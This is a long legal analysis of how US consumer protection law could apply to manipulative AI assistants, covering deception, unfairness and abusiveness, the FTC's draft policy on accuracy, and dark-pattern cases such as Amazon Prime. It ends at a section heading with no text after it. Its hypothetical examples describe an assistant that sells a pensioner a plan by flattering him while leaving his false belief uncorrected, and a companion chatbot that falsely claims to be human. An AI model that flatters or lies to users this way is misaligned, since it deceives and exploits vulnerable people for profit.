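# Consumer law's ban on abusive practices as a test for manipulative AI assistants

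## What the law forbids and which AI assistants it reaches

In the United States, consumer protection law forbids businesses to deceive customers or treat them unfairly. In some fields it also forbids "abusive" practices, which take unreasonable advantage of a customer's confusion, weakness or trust. The two main federal agencies are the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which covers most of the economy, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees consumer finance. State attorneys general enforce their states' own consumer statutes. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules before anyone sold an AI assistant, meaning a chatbot or agent that runs on a language model and answers, advises or acts for a user.

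Suppose that a retired man uses the free version of a general-purpose assistant to write letters to his pension fund. He sees a notice that he has reached the day's message limit, thinks his letters will disappear, and asks the assistant whether he has to pay to keep them. The free version keeps them, but the assistant replies only that his letters are unusually clear and moving, that a man who takes such care over his affairs deserves a tool to match, and that the paid plan, at $20 a month, would give him peace of mind. He buys the plan. Which law, if any, forbids this sale depends on what kind of product the assistant sold and on the state where the man lives.

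Nobody at the company needs to have written that sales pitch. A language model first learns to continue text from a very large body of writing, and developers then train it on human approval. Usually, people compare two answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices, and the developers adjust the assistant until its answers score well. Raters acting in good faith may still prefer the answer that agrees with them or praises their work, especially where they cannot check the facts. The reward model learns that preference along with the preference for accuracy, and further training can strengthen both. The result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to seek approval by agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. Thumbs-up ratings from customers can have the same effect. Developers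 can counter it, for instance by telling raters to mark down unearned praise, so the amount of flattery in a finished product is partly their choice.

### The three prohibitions

A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, meaning something likely to affect the consumer's choice. A literally true statement can still be deceptive if its overall message is false.

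A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

Abusiveness turns on exploitation. A practice is abusive if it materially interferes with a consumer's ability to understand a term or condition of a product. It is also abusive if it takes unreasonable advantage of any one of the following:

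- the consumer's lack of understanding of the product's material risks, costs or conditions;
- the consumer's inability to protect his or her own interests in choosing or using the product;
- the consumer's reasonable reliance on the company to act in the consumer's interests.

The pensioner has a fair claim of deception, since he asked a direct question and the reply let a false belief stand. Unfairness fits less well because he lost $20 and can cancel, although small losses across many customers can add up to a substantial injury. Abusiveness fits best, because the company made money from his misunderstanding of how the free version works. According to the CFPB's *Statement of Policy Regarding Prohibition on Abusive Acts or Practices* (2023), abusiveness and deception, unlike unfairness, require no proof of substantial injury. None of the three definitions mentions intent, so a company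 cannot defeat such a claim just by showing that the flattery was an unintended result of training.

### How Congress came to add "abusive"

Congress left the older terms open on purpose. The Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914 outlawed "unfair methods of competition" without defining them, and the Supreme Court explained in 1934 that Congress had chosen the phrase so that its meaning could be worked out case by case. That ban concerned harm to competition, and in 1938 the Wheeler-Lea Act added one on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", also without defining them. The present test for unfairness entered the statute only in 1994, after the FTC had developed it in practice.

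A cheated customer cannot sue under the 1938 ban; only the FTC can enforce it. In the 1970s and 1980s, states passed their own statutes, modeled partly on the federal law, and today every state lets both a state agency and the customer sue in at least some cases. *Consumer Protection in the States* (2018), a survey by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, describes these statutes as the main protection for consumers in everyday transactions.

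The word "abusive" entered the general law of consumer finance because of the mortgage crisis. Once lenders could sell their loans to investors, they lost their traditional reason to check that borrowers could repay, and they profited from loans that borrowers had no means of repaying. In 2007 Sheila Bair, then chair of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, told a House committee that unfairness "can be a restrictive legal standard". She suggested adding a more flexible standard, "abusive", which already appeared in a federal law on high-cost mortgages. Congress adopted the idea in the Consumer Financial Protection Act of 2010, which also created the CFPB. According to the Senate report, the aim was to cover practices "where providers unreasonably take advantage of consumers". The incentive problem is similar when an AI assistant's maker earns more if the user misunderstands, so the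 2010 standard is a natural one to try on such an assistant.

### The limit to consumer finance

Congress limited the federal ban on abusive practices to consumer financial products and services. The ban applies to a "covered person" or "service provider", roughly a company that offers such products and the firms that supply it. It covers a bank whose chatbot talks a customer into overdraft cover he does not understand, but not a company that sells a pensioner a plan for writing letters. The FTC could still pursue the second company for deception or unfairness, because the 1938 ban on those practices is not limited to finance.

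The federal abusiveness test can serve as a voluntary standard for general-purpose assistants. A developer can write it into a model's rules and an auditor can measure the model against it, but a company does not break federal law merely by failing the test.

The 2010 Act's definition of financial services includes advising consumers on their individual financial matters and processing payments. An enforcer could therefore argue that the Act covers borderline products, such as a general-purpose assistant that recommends a particular loan or an agent that pays a user's bills. Federal laws on debt collection and telemarketing also use the term "abusive", but each applies only to its own narrow field.

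### State laws that go further

The 2010 Act lets a state attorney general sue under the federal ban, but only in cases involving finance. To go beyond finance, a state needs its own law. The CFPB's *Strengthening State-Level Consumer Protections* (2025) urged states to add "abusive" to their general consumer statutes and offered model wording. The model's first sentence covers "any trade or commerce", but the definition below it still contains the phrase "consumer financial product or service". A legislature that copied the model word for word would therefore keep the federal restriction to finance.

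New York's ban on abusive practices is broader than the federal one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the FAIR Business Practices Act on 19 December 2025, and it took effect on 17 February 2026. Until then, the state's general consumer statute banned only deception. The new text, in the New York State Senate's *Deceptive acts and practices unlawful* (2025), bans unfair, deceptive or abusive practices "in the conduct of any business, trade or commerce". Its definition of abusiveness is almost identical to the federal one, but it refers to a "product or service" rather than a financial product or service. A company that sells a chatbot subscription to a New Yorker is subject to the ban even if its offices are in another state.

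The December text of the law is partly out of date, because Hochul signed an amendment, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S8811* (2026), on 27 March 2026. The amendment repealed a statement of purpose that had mentioned harm from "new and emerging technologies" and removed two provisions that would have extended the law beyond the protection of consumers. It left the definition of "abusive" unchanged. According to the law firm Hinshaw's *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment to the New York FAIR Business Practices* (2026), the main effect is to keep the courts' older requirement that conduct be "consumer-oriented", which in practice means that it must affect the public at large and not just the parties to a private dispute. An AI assistant probably meets this requirement more easily than a human salesman does, because the same model talks to every customer. An enforcer also does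 not have to prove a pattern of repeated conduct, because New York's highest court held in *Oswego Laborers v. Marine Midland Bank* (1995) that a broader impact on consumers at large is enough.

The pensioner himself could not sue under the new ban on abusive practices, because in New York only the attorney general can sue over unfair or abusive practices. The attorney general can ask a court to stop the practice and order the money returned. A private person can sue over deception, for actual damages or $50, whichever is greater.

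vLex's *State Oversight*, an article from before the act passed, called it unclear how New York courts would read "abusive". Governor Hochul wrote in her approval memorandum, which Hinshaw quotes, that courts should interpret the terms "in a manner consistent with federal law". The memorandum does not bind judges, but the state's definition nearly copies the federal one, and it would be surprising if courts ignored the federal decisions about banks and lenders. Those decisions therefore matter to a chatbot company in New York even though the federal ban does not apply to it.

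An older provision of the New York statute could weaken the new ban. It gives a business a complete defence if its conduct is subject to, and complies with, the rules and statutes that the FTC or another federal agency administers. A chatbot company could argue that a practice that is neither deceptive nor unfair complies with the FTC Act, so a claim that it is abusive must fail. If courts accepted this argument, the ban on abusive practices would have very little effect outside finance. That is a good reason to expect courts to reject it, but the statute's text does not rule it out.

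Maryland's consumer statute, in Counsel Stack's *Maryland § 13-303*, forbids any "unfair, abusive, or deceptive trade practice" in the sale of consumer goods and services, but doesn't define "abusive". A chatbot subscription is a consumer service, so the ban covers it. The accompanying list of forbidden practices, in Counsel Stack's *Maryland § 13-301*, consists mostly of false statements, omissions and breaches of other named statutes, and no item explains what makes a practice abusive. The list is open-ended, so a court could adopt the federal meaning. To avoid arguing about the word, an enforcer could plead the pensioner's case as an omission, since Maryland also bans failure to state a material fact where the failure "deceives or tends to deceive".

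California, home to many of the large AI companies, limits its ban on abusive practices to finance, as federal law does. Public.Law's *Financial Code section 90003* applies to covered persons and service providers "with respect to consumer financial products or services". A state regulation, in Justia's *Unfair, Deceptive, and Abusive Acts and Practices*, extends the ban to commercial financing. If the pensioner had lived in California, the state would have had to rely on its general law against unfair and deceptive business practices.

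Other states address the same conduct by banning "unconscionable" practices, an older term for grossly one-sided or exploitative ones. The Kansas Legislature's *Unconscionable acts and practices* (2023) forbids suppliers to use them in a consumer transaction, whether before, during or after the deal. Kansas courts must consider, among other things, whether the supplier took advantage of a consumer who could not reasonably protect his interests because of infirmity, ignorance or illiteracy. This is close to the federal ground about inability to protect oneself, but it is not limited to finance. The supplier's state of mind also matters, because the court looks at circumstances that the supplier "knew or had reason to know". The pensioner typed his mistake into the chat, where no employee may have read it, so a Kansas court would have to decide whether the company had reason to know of it.

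Oregon bans "unconscionable tactics", but consumers there could not enforce the ban themselves when NCLC surveyed state laws in 2018. The survey counted 39 states, plus the District of Columbia, with at least a fairly broad ban on unfair or unconscionable acts that both consumers and a state agency could enforce. Some states, including New York, have changed their laws since then. Still, in most of the country an enforcer has some legal basis for challenging an exploitative sale that involves no false statement.

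### Who enforces these laws now

The federal ban on abusiveness remains in force, but on 12 May 2025 its main enforcer, the CFPB, withdrew 67 guidance documents, including its 2023 statement on how it read "abusive". As NCLC (2025) recounts, the bureau criticised none of the interpretations in them. It objected to issuing informal guidance at all, and said it was reducing its own enforcement and leaving most of the work to others. Three days later it rescinded its broad reading of the states' power to enforce the 2010 Act.

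These steps did not change the statute, including the section that lets state attorneys general sue. The 2023 statement never had the force of law, and a court that finds its reasoning persuasive can still adopt it. NCLC makes that argument on behalf of lawyers who represent consumers, but it would be hard for a company to dispute, because the weight of informal guidance has always depended on its reasoning. But a company can no longer treat the document as the bureau's current position.

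The states are therefore the likelier source of cases about AI assistants. *Compliance in the wild west* (Taylor, Friedman and Waltz, 2026) describes attorneys general who apply their general consumer statutes to AI without waiting for new legislation. In December 2025 attorneys general from more than 40 states and territories wrote to the major AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs" and asked them, among other things, to curb answers that tell users only what they want to hear. The letter shows what these officials intend to look at, but it does not establish that sycophancy breaks any statute, and it does not bind the courts.

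New York's attorney general, Letitia James, now has the most broadly worded law to enforce, and Skadden's *Businesses Beware* (2026) advises companies with customers in the state to review their use of AI and algorithms. WilmerHale's *Governor Hochul Signs the New York FAIR Business Practices Act Into Law* (2026) lists James's examples of conduct the new law might cover, including taking advantage of people with limited English and obscuring prices and fees. Chatbots are not among her examples, but a man who misreads a notice about his account, and pays because the seller's assistant let his mistake stand, is in much the same position as those customers.

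## Testing whether an assistant deceives

Deception is often the first claim an enforcer will consider against an AI assistant, because the federal ban on it extends beyond finance. The FTC's (1983) *Policy Statement on Deception*, a letter to a House committee chairman, defines deception with a three-part test drawn from the agency's decided cases. An enforcer must show that the company said, left out or did something that would probably mislead a reasonable consumer on a point that matters to the consumer's decisions. Two commissioners dissented, but the FTC still uses the test, and in 2026 it proposed to apply it to how companies train AI models.

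### Representations, omissions and practices

The meaning of an express claim is clear from its words. If a company advertises that its assistant deletes every conversation after a day, but the company keeps them for a year, nobody needs to argue about what the advertisement meant.

Implied claims are harder to identify. The FTC considers the whole document, which phrases appear side by side, and the nature of the claim and the sale. The label on Listerine mouthwash once carried the words "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" just before a line that mentioned colds and sore throats. Neither phrase promised to cure a cold, but the FTC held that together they conveyed that message. The pensioner's chat is similar. He asked whether he had to pay to keep his letters, and the reply recommended a paid plan that would give him peace of mind. That would be an ordinary sales line on its own, but as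 an answer to his question it implies that the letters are at risk.

If the implication is less clear, the FTC asks for outside evidence, such as a survey, an expert's opinion or consumers' testimony. It does not have to show that the practice fooled anyone. Chat logs should make deception by an assistant easier to prove than deception by a door-to-door salesman, because a log preserves the exact wording of the pitch.

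A seller need not volunteer every useful fact, but its silence is deceptive if its own words, or the setting of the sale, create a false belief that the missing fact would correct. The FTC applied this rule to a dealer who sold late-model used cars without revealing how their previous users had treated them, since a buyer who pays close to list price will assume that nothing has impaired the car's value. It dismissed a complaint against a company that sold unmarked craft goods in Alaska, because the FTC's lawyers had not shown that shoppers assumed Alaska Natives had made the goods by hand. Many arguments about AI assistants also depend on what users assume without being told, and the craft case shows that the FTC sometimes needs evidence of such assumptions.

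### The reasonable consumer

A company is not liable for every misunderstanding. The FTC's stock example is a person who believes that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But a reading can be reasonable even if it is not the only or most common one, and a practice is deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers. The FTC also presumes that a reading is reasonable if the company meant to convey it.

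Deception is judged by the net impression, the overall message a reasonable consumer takes away. In 1963 a court described this method as viewing "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". For a chatbot, the net impression also depends on the earlier conversation, the labels on the screen and the button under the reply. A reviewer who reads the assistant's answers one at a time, without the questions, could approve every sentence and miss that the exchange as a whole was deceptive.

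If a company directs a practice at a particular group, the FTC judges the practice from the standpoint of an ordinary member of that group. Its examples are children, the elderly and the terminally ill, the last of whom may be especially susceptible to exaggerated claims of a cure. The rule can also help the seller, since the FTC judges a drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know. A companion chatbot, one designed or used mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support, would face a stricter standard if its maker advertised it to the recently bereaved.

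General-purpose assistants fit this rule less well. Their makers sell them to everyone, but the model adapts each reply to one person, who may have mentioned being 81 and confused by the app. The closest precedent in the 1983 statement is a land-sales case in which the FTC judged the sales talk in light of "the sophistication and understanding of the persons" who heard it. An enforcer could argue from that case that a reply written for a confused user should be judged by its likely effect on such a user.

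The FTC generally does not pursue claims about matters of taste, honest opinions, or boasts that nobody takes seriously. An opinion can still be deceptive if the speaker does not hold it or misstates the basis for it, or if the listener reasonably takes it as a statement of fact. The FTC generally treats expert opinions as statements of fact, because people are entitled to rely on them. An assistant's assessment of a lease or a rash looks more like expert opinion than taste, at least if the company has promoted the assistant for such questions.

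### Disclosures that come too late

Under the 1983 statement, a company may have deceived people even if the truth was available somewhere, which is a defence companies often raise. Accurate text or fine print may not correct a false headline, because many people read only the headline. The FTC found deception where encyclopedia salesmen misrepresented why they were visiting, even though the householder learned the truth before buying anything. In a case about car loans, the written contract correctly stated that credit insurance was optional, but salesmen had talked some buyers into ignoring it. A money-back guarantee is no defence either, so it would do a company little good to argue that the user could have cancelled.

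Some disclosures do work. The FTC accepted one in a contest advertisement with a possibly misleading headline, because nobody could enter without reading the text that corrected it. By that reasoning, a sentence in the terms of service would do little to help the pensioner, but telling him in the reply that the free version keeps his letters would remove the false impression before he reached the payment page.

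### Materiality

The FTC presumes that express claims are material. It presumes the same of implied claims that the seller intended, information about health, safety, cost or what the product is for, and omitted facts that the seller knew, or should have known, an ordinary buyer would need. The seller can rebut these presumptions. Where none applies, the FTC may look for a survey, credible testimony or a price difference showing that buyers care.

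A claim can also be material because it affects how people use a product after buying it, as in an FTC complaint about inaccurate instructions for fitting an oil filter. Someone who uses an assistant for free can therefore still have a material false belief about it, for instance about who reads their conversations.

The FTC is slower to act over cheap, frequently bought products that customers can easily judge for themselves, since a seller who wants repeat business has little reason to lie about them. This reasoning is weaker for an assistant that costs $20 a month, because people often ask it questions whose answers they cannot check, and a customer who never discovers an error won't cancel because of it.

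### Claims about the assistant and claims by it

So far the FTC's deception cases about AI have mostly concerned what companies said about their products. DoNotPay promoted its chatbot as able to replace a lawyer, and Workado misrepresented the accuracy of a tool for detecting AI-written text. The FTC issued final orders in these cases in January and August 2025. Such cases need no new legal theory, because the company makes an express claim about what its product can do, the claim bears on the decision to buy, and the FTC asks for the evidence. Making an objective claim without a reasonable basis is itself deceptive, because the claim implies that such a basis exists. Sayyed (2026), who criticises much of the FTC's later proposal, considers both cases sound applications of settled law.

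What an assistant says in conversation is a separate matter. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three advocacy groups, argue that the FTC Act covers representations about products but not the content of expressive products. That distinction makes sense when an assistant gets the date of a battle wrong, since its maker has made no claim about the battle. But it is a poor fit for the pensioner's case, where the output was itself a statement about the product, made during a sale. The 1983 statement covers what salesmen say aloud, and if the law treats the assistant's words as the company's own, there is no obvious reason to exempt a sales pitch written by software.

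### A chatbot that insists it is human

Suppose a company sells a companion chatbot whose characters have names and life stories. A widower spends his evenings chatting with Maya, whose profile describes a night nurse in Ohio. After a week he sincerely asks whether he is talking to a real person. The chatbot replies that he is, that Maya types between rounds, and that the small "AI" label at the top of the screen is there only for legal reasons. The next day his free messages run out and he pays $15 for another month.

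The reply is an express false statement about the product. If the company also instructed the model never to admit to being software, an enforcer can challenge that instruction as a practice affecting all the company's customers. The company is hiding that the customer is talking to software, much as the encyclopedia salesmen hid the purpose of their visit. The FTC (2016) has applied the same test to disguised advertisements.

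The company would probably argue that no reasonable person believes Maya is real, because the app carries a label and everyone knows that such chatbots exist. That argument might succeed against a user who never asked, but it is weak against one who asked directly and received a false answer. The reply also explained the label away, much as the car salesmen persuaded buyers to disregard the warning in their contracts. If the company advertises to widowed people, the FTC would ask how an ordinary widowed person would have understood the answer.

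The outcome changes if the widower set up the fiction himself, say by asking the chatbot to play a nurse who denies being a machine. A reasonable user would then take the denial as part of the game, until he stops playing and sincerely asks whether he is talking to a machine. A transcript will not always show when he stopped playing.

Materiality is the easiest part to show, since the FTC presumes it for express claims. The company could try to rebut the presumption with a survey showing that its customers know Maya is a program and pay anyway. It could not argue that software comforts people as well as a nurse does, because the FTC does not ask whether consumers' preferences are justified. A notice on the payment page that Maya is a program might come too late, since the customer had already reached that page because of the lie.

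The case would be weaker if the developer had trained the model to admit being software and the model denied it in an isolated reply. One false statement can meet the definition of deception, but an enforcer would want to know how often the model makes it and what the company did when it found out.

### The FTC's proposal on accuracy

In July 2026 the FTC proposed extending the test from claims about AI products to the design of those products' answers, in a draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). When it announced the draft, the FTC (2026) warned that companies that distort outputs to serve "undisclosed ideological objectives" could be deceiving their customers.

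According to the law firm Steptoe, the FTC reasons that companies market AI systems as tools for solving problems, and so have "explicitly and implicitly" promised the best outputs the technology reasonably allows. The trade publication PPC Land (2026) lists some of the slogans cited as evidence, including Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". In a passage quoted by the think tank TechFreedom (2026), the FTC adds that truth and accuracy are "in many cases implicit objectives" of a user's request.

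To show how much people trust the answers, the FTC cites a developer's finding that consumers accept outputs without further fact-checking over 90% of the time. PPC Land traces the number to a *Forbes* column about research by Anthropic and describes it as a share of users, but the draft, as Steptoe quotes it, gives a share of occasions. Someone who checks one answer in twenty would not count as a user who never checks, though 95% of their answers would count as unchecked. Either way, the figure shows that errors often go uncaught. It is little evidence of what people believe the company is aiming at, because someone may skip checking when the question is trivial.

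The FTC concludes from the promise and the trust that a company probably deceives its customers if it deliberately steers outputs towards goals the customers neither asked for nor expect, without telling them. Its examples include a model trained to correct what its developer regards as "historical injustices" in the facts, and answers altered under public pressure or to comply with a state law. The theory does not cover ordinary hallucinations, meaning false answers that result from technical limits.

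A company can avoid a charge of deception by disclosing what it does. According to the FTC's summary, reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the company must make clear that it is putting other objectives ahead of those that consumers requested or would expect. Disclosure in the terms of service is not enough, nor is a single notice that later disappears into fine print. The further the system departs from what users expect, the more "persistent and prominent" the disclosure must be, which turns the 1983 rule about headlines and fine print into a sliding scale.

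The proposal does not yet appear to be final. The FTC's entry in the *Federal Register* still listed it as proposed on 31 August 2026, a month after comments closed. AI Law Wiki's *News FTC AI Policy Statement 2026* wrongly reports that the FTC issued the statement on 11 March 2026, perhaps because that was the deadline in the executive order that called for it. Even a final version would not bind the courts. The law firm BCLP (2026) describes policy statements as normally the least binding form of agency guidance.

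### What critics say about the proposal

Apart from free-speech objections, the main complaint is that developers cannot tell from the draft what they may do. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, writes that beyond a few straightforward examples, the FTC does not identify which practices would break the law. Nearly every developer tunes its models for safety, and PPC Land notes that the draft does not mark where such tuning ends and forbidden steering begins. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF point out that the FTC also specifies no wording, form or threshold for the disclosure rule.

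The same groups argue that there is no neutral model to depart from, because a model has little practical use after its first stage of training and everything that later makes it useful reflects someone's choices. The trade group ACT adds that developers routinely balance accuracy against privacy, safety, clarity and the user's purpose, and that the best response from a creative-writing tool differs from that of a health application. These are good reasons not to grade a whole model as accurate or inaccurate. They are weaker reasons not to grade a single factual answer, and the three groups accept that individual facts in an output can be right or wrong.

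The FTC offers little evidence about consumers. The three groups observe that it cites no survey, study or complaint data for what it says people expect, and Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) objects that it identifies no false advertisement or deceived customer. The FTC calls the expectation of undistorted answers "eminently reasonable", and the 1983 statement lets it presume some beliefs without proof. The presumption is plausible for a hidden political slant in answers to factual questions. It is much less plausible for the many smaller compromises that developers make, where the FTC would need the kind of proof that was missing in the Alaskan craft case.

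ICLE also doubts that reasonable users expect accuracy, given how often companies warn them. OpenAI states that accuracy "will never reach 100%", and Anthropic, in its terms, tells users not to rely on outputs without confirming them independently. ICLE thinks these specific warnings would probably outweigh broad slogans. But the warnings are about mistakes, which the FTC has already excluded. A user can know that an assistant makes mistakes without knowing that its maker trained it to prefer some other goal to the right answer.

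The sharpest dispute is about bias. Colorado's AI law can make developers liable for discriminatory results when customers use their systems. The FTC fears that a developer will respond by sacrificing accuracy for "equity" and hiding it. On this reasoning, the deception is hiding the change, so a developer that announced it would be safe. But the FTC also writes of "the loss of accuracy" that such goals "necessitate", as if correcting bias always made a system less accurate. NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* calls that false and contrary to more than a decade of work on evaluating AI systems. Beaudet, writing for an industry group, gives the example of facial recognition, which needs fine-tuning to work equally well on black and white faces.

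The critics are right about facial recognition, because there the correction removes errors and gives the customer a more accurate product. Other corrections can involve a trade-off. A lender might adjust a model's predictions so that two groups receive loans at similar rates, and the adjusted scores might then predict defaults less well. The FTC's argument for disclosure makes sense when there is such a trade-off but doesn't apply when the correction only removes errors, and the draft does not separate the two cases.

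### Whether the proposal would cover sycophancy

The FTC's examples are political, but its reasoning applies more broadly. Stanford Law School's *When (or How) Principles Can Become Law* (2026) notes that the company's motive is irrelevant under the proposal, and that steering for profit counts as much as steering public opinion. A sycophantic assistant also gives less accurate answers without telling the user.

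For example, a woman asks an assistant whether her plan to put her savings into a restaurant is sound. The assistant mostly encourages her because the plan is hers, though it would have listed serious faults if she had presented the plan as a stranger's. On the FTC's reasoning, the company promised her the best answer it could reasonably provide but gave her a worse one, which could easily affect her decision. Comparing the assistant's two answers also avoids the argument about neutral models, because it doesn't require knowing what an ideal assistant would have told her.

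The FTC's theory concerns deliberate steering, but sycophancy usually begins as a side effect of training on human approval. A developer that tries to remove it and only partly succeeds can fairly call what remains a technical limit, like hallucination. A developer has a weaker claim to that defense if it knows from its tests that a new version flatters people more, sees that they come back more often, and releases the version for that reason. Companies that never measured sycophancy fall between these two cases. The 1983 test does not require intent, so an enforcer could also leave the proposal aside and bring an ordinary case against any company that advertised candid advice but whose assistant flattered users.

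Whether a reply is deceptive also depends on what the user asked for. Someone who asks for encouragement before an exam has not been promised a critique. Praise for a poem is harder to challenge as deceptive than agreement with a false belief about a medicine, because praise is normally opinion. The FTC can act on opinions that the speaker does not honestly hold, but it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to honestly hold an opinion.

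If the proposal did apply, the developer would have to reduce the flattery or disclose it prominently. A line in the terms of service about a "supportive" assistant would fail the FTC's standard. A permanent notice beside the answers, warning that the assistant tends to agree with whoever is asking, might pass. Few companies would want to display one, so the rule would probably push them to reduce the flattery. But a company that did display it could keep flattering its users, and a claim of deception would no longer help them, even if they had read the notice and come to depend on the praise anyway.

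## Testing whether a design traps users: unfairness and the dark-pattern cases

A practice can be unfair even if it misleads nobody. Enforcers have therefore used the bans on both unfair practices and deception against dark patterns, which are designs that mislead, pressure or obstruct people so that they make choices they otherwise would not. Most of the cases concern buttons and menus, but an AI assistant can pressure and obstruct people through conversation, where some parts of the unfairness test are harder to apply.

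### The three parts of the test

Under the unfairness test in section 45(n) of title 15 of the U.S. Code (2018), the injury must be substantial, consumers must not reasonably have been able to avoid it, and the benefits of the practice must not outweigh it. Congress took the test from a letter that the FTC sent to two senators in 1980. One example in the letter is a company whose servicemen took customers' furnaces apart and refused to reassemble them until the owners agreed to buy parts or services. The owners lost money, had little choice once the furnace was in pieces, and gained nothing from the tactic.

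The injury is usually financial, though an unwarranted risk to health or safety also counts. The FTC ignores trivial or speculative harm, but it adds up small losses across many people. In 1980 the pest-control company Orkin raised annual fees that it had promised in older contracts never to raise. The increases cost each customer little, but they brought in more than $7 million from about 200,000 contracts, and in 1988 a federal appeals court agreed with the FTC that the injury was substantial. If an assistant made the $20 sale from the pensioner example to 100,000 people, they would lose $2 million in total.

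Avoidability depends on whether customers had a real choice. The FTC normally trusts them to compare products and reject bad ones, and steps in when a seller "unreasonably creates or takes advantage of an obstacle" to that choice. It does not expect them to hire an expert to test everything they buy, though such expensive precautions could in principle prevent almost any injury. The court in the Orkin case asked whether customers had reason to expect the harm and a means of preventing it, or knew of a way to undo it afterwards.

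The third part of the test weighs the harm a practice does against its benefits. A seller who leaves out complex technical data may make it harder for consumers to choose well, but may also charge less. The FTC also considers the burdens a remedy would impose, including paperwork and weaker incentives to innovate.

In 1980 the FTC thought that a clear public policy could sometimes establish unfairness without separate proof of injury. The statute now allows the FTC to consider public policy as evidence but not as the main basis for a finding of unfairness. An enforcer therefore has to show that a practice harms consumers, not just that most people disapprove of manipulation.

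### How dark patterns arise and how well they work

*Dark Patterns and Consumer Protection Law for App Makers* (Dickinson, 2026) explains how a company can produce a dark pattern by accident. Developers often run A/B tests, in which they show two versions of a screen to different customers and keep the one that sells more. A version may win because it confuses people, and a developer who looks only at the sales figures will not notice. Training an AI assistant on human approval can produce flattery in much the same way.

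Dickinson also warns against treating every dark pattern as illegal. One study found them in 95% of 240 popular apps, but it counted any interface that seemed to benefit the company instead of the user. A survey of 11,000 shopping websites found deceptive practices on 183, or under 2%. His test is whether a design would mislead a reasonable user. That is right for deception but too narrow for unfairness, since a cancellation process can be clear and still take so long that people give up and keep paying.

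*Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), by Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz, reports the best-known experiment on these designs. Nearly 2,000 American adults took a privacy survey and were then told they were being signed up for a fictitious data-protection plan, free at first and then with a monthly fee. A control group could simply accept or decline, and 11.3% accepted. A second group saw mild dark patterns, such as a button marked as recommended and a demand for a reason if they declined, and 25.8% accepted. In a third group, people who tried to decline also had to sit through timed pages about identity theft and answer a confusingly worded final question, and 41.9% of the group accepted.

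About 30 in every 100 people in the third group therefore seem to have accepted only because of the design. This is relevant to avoidability as well as injury, because it is hard to argue that customers could easily have resisted a design when so many did not. The aggressive version angered people, but the mild one doubled sign-ups with little backlash, so a company cannot rely on complaints to detect a problem. Less educated participants were especially susceptible to the mild version. In a second experiment, hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked best, while messages urging people to act immediately did not increase sales.

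*Bringing Dark Patterns to Light*, an FTC staff report published in September 2022, sorts dark patterns into those that create false beliefs, those that hide or delay important information, those that lead to unauthorised charges, and those that undermine privacy choices. It says that several patterns used together tend to have a stronger effect than any one alone, and that a company should fix a design once it learns the design is misleading people. A staff report creates no new rules, but a large company would find it hard to claim afterwards that it was unaware of the problem.

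### The subscription statute and Amazon Prime

For subscriptions, the FTC has a more specific law. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA) covers internet sales in which the seller treats a customer's silence as agreement to further charges, as with a plan that renews until the customer cancels. The seller must:

- disclose all material terms clearly and conspicuously before obtaining billing information;
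- get the customer's express informed consent before charging;
- provide "simple mechanisms" for stopping the charges.

Under the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), the FTC does not have to prove substantial injury or weigh it against benefits, and it can seek civil penalties for a first offence if the company knew or should have known it was breaking the law. Many AI assistants are sold as subscriptions that renew automatically, so their makers must follow ROSCA.

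The largest case concerned Amazon Prime, a membership that includes faster delivery. *Federal Trade Commission v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2025), an order by Judge John Chun of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, describes how Amazon showed many shoppers a page during checkout with a large orange button offering free delivery. Clicking it enrolled them in Prime, even if they never completed their purchase. On one version of the page, shoppers could continue without enrolling only by clicking a link that read "No thanks, I do not want FREE delivery".

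Members who wanted to leave had to confirm their decision on three successive pages, in a process that Amazon called Iliad. The first page had a button marked "Cancel My Benefits" that only led to the next page. Amazon changed the label to "Continue to Cancel" in 2021 after the European Commission raised concerns, but did not change it in the United States until October 2022.

Amazon's own documents supplied much of the evidence. One stated that "customers sign up without knowing they did", and another called unintentional enrolment "an unspoken cancer". A third described Iliad's goal as keeping more of the members who tried to cancel. The FTC also had data showing that many people who started to cancel but failed used no Prime benefits in the next 90 days, which suggests they had not changed their minds about cancelling.

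Chun decided part of the case himself on 17 September 2025. He held that ROSCA covers Prime, and that Amazon had broken the law by collecting billing information before disclosing the terms. He also held two executives personally liable for any violations proved against the company. He left a jury to decide whether the disclosures were clear, whether customers had consented and whether cancelling was simple, because Amazon had evidence in its favour. It offered a study in which consumers could find and complete the cancellation process, and testimony that other subscription services used similar designs.

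Amazon settled on 25 September, days after the trial began, so no jury answered those questions. According to the FTC, Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to an estimated 35 million customers. It also agreed to give shoppers a clear button for declining Prime and to let people cancel by the same method they used to join. Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025) notes that neither the company nor the executives admitted guilt.

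The case is therefore a weaker precedent than its size suggests. Chun's finding about billing information concerns the order of two steps, not manipulation. He also treated the outcome of the claim under the general FTC Act as dependent on the ROSCA claim, so he never applied the three-part unfairness test to Prime.

His earlier reasoning about context may be more useful. In the same court's *Order Denying Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2024), Chun compared Prime with Audible, an Amazon subsidiary whose similar disclosures another judge had approved. Audible's customers came to start a trial and saw the terms above the button, on a page that asked for their card details, whereas Prime's customers were trying to buy something else and the terms were in smaller print below the button. An assistant that brings up a paid plan while someone is writing to a pension fund is closer to Prime than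 to Audible.

### Other rulings by judges

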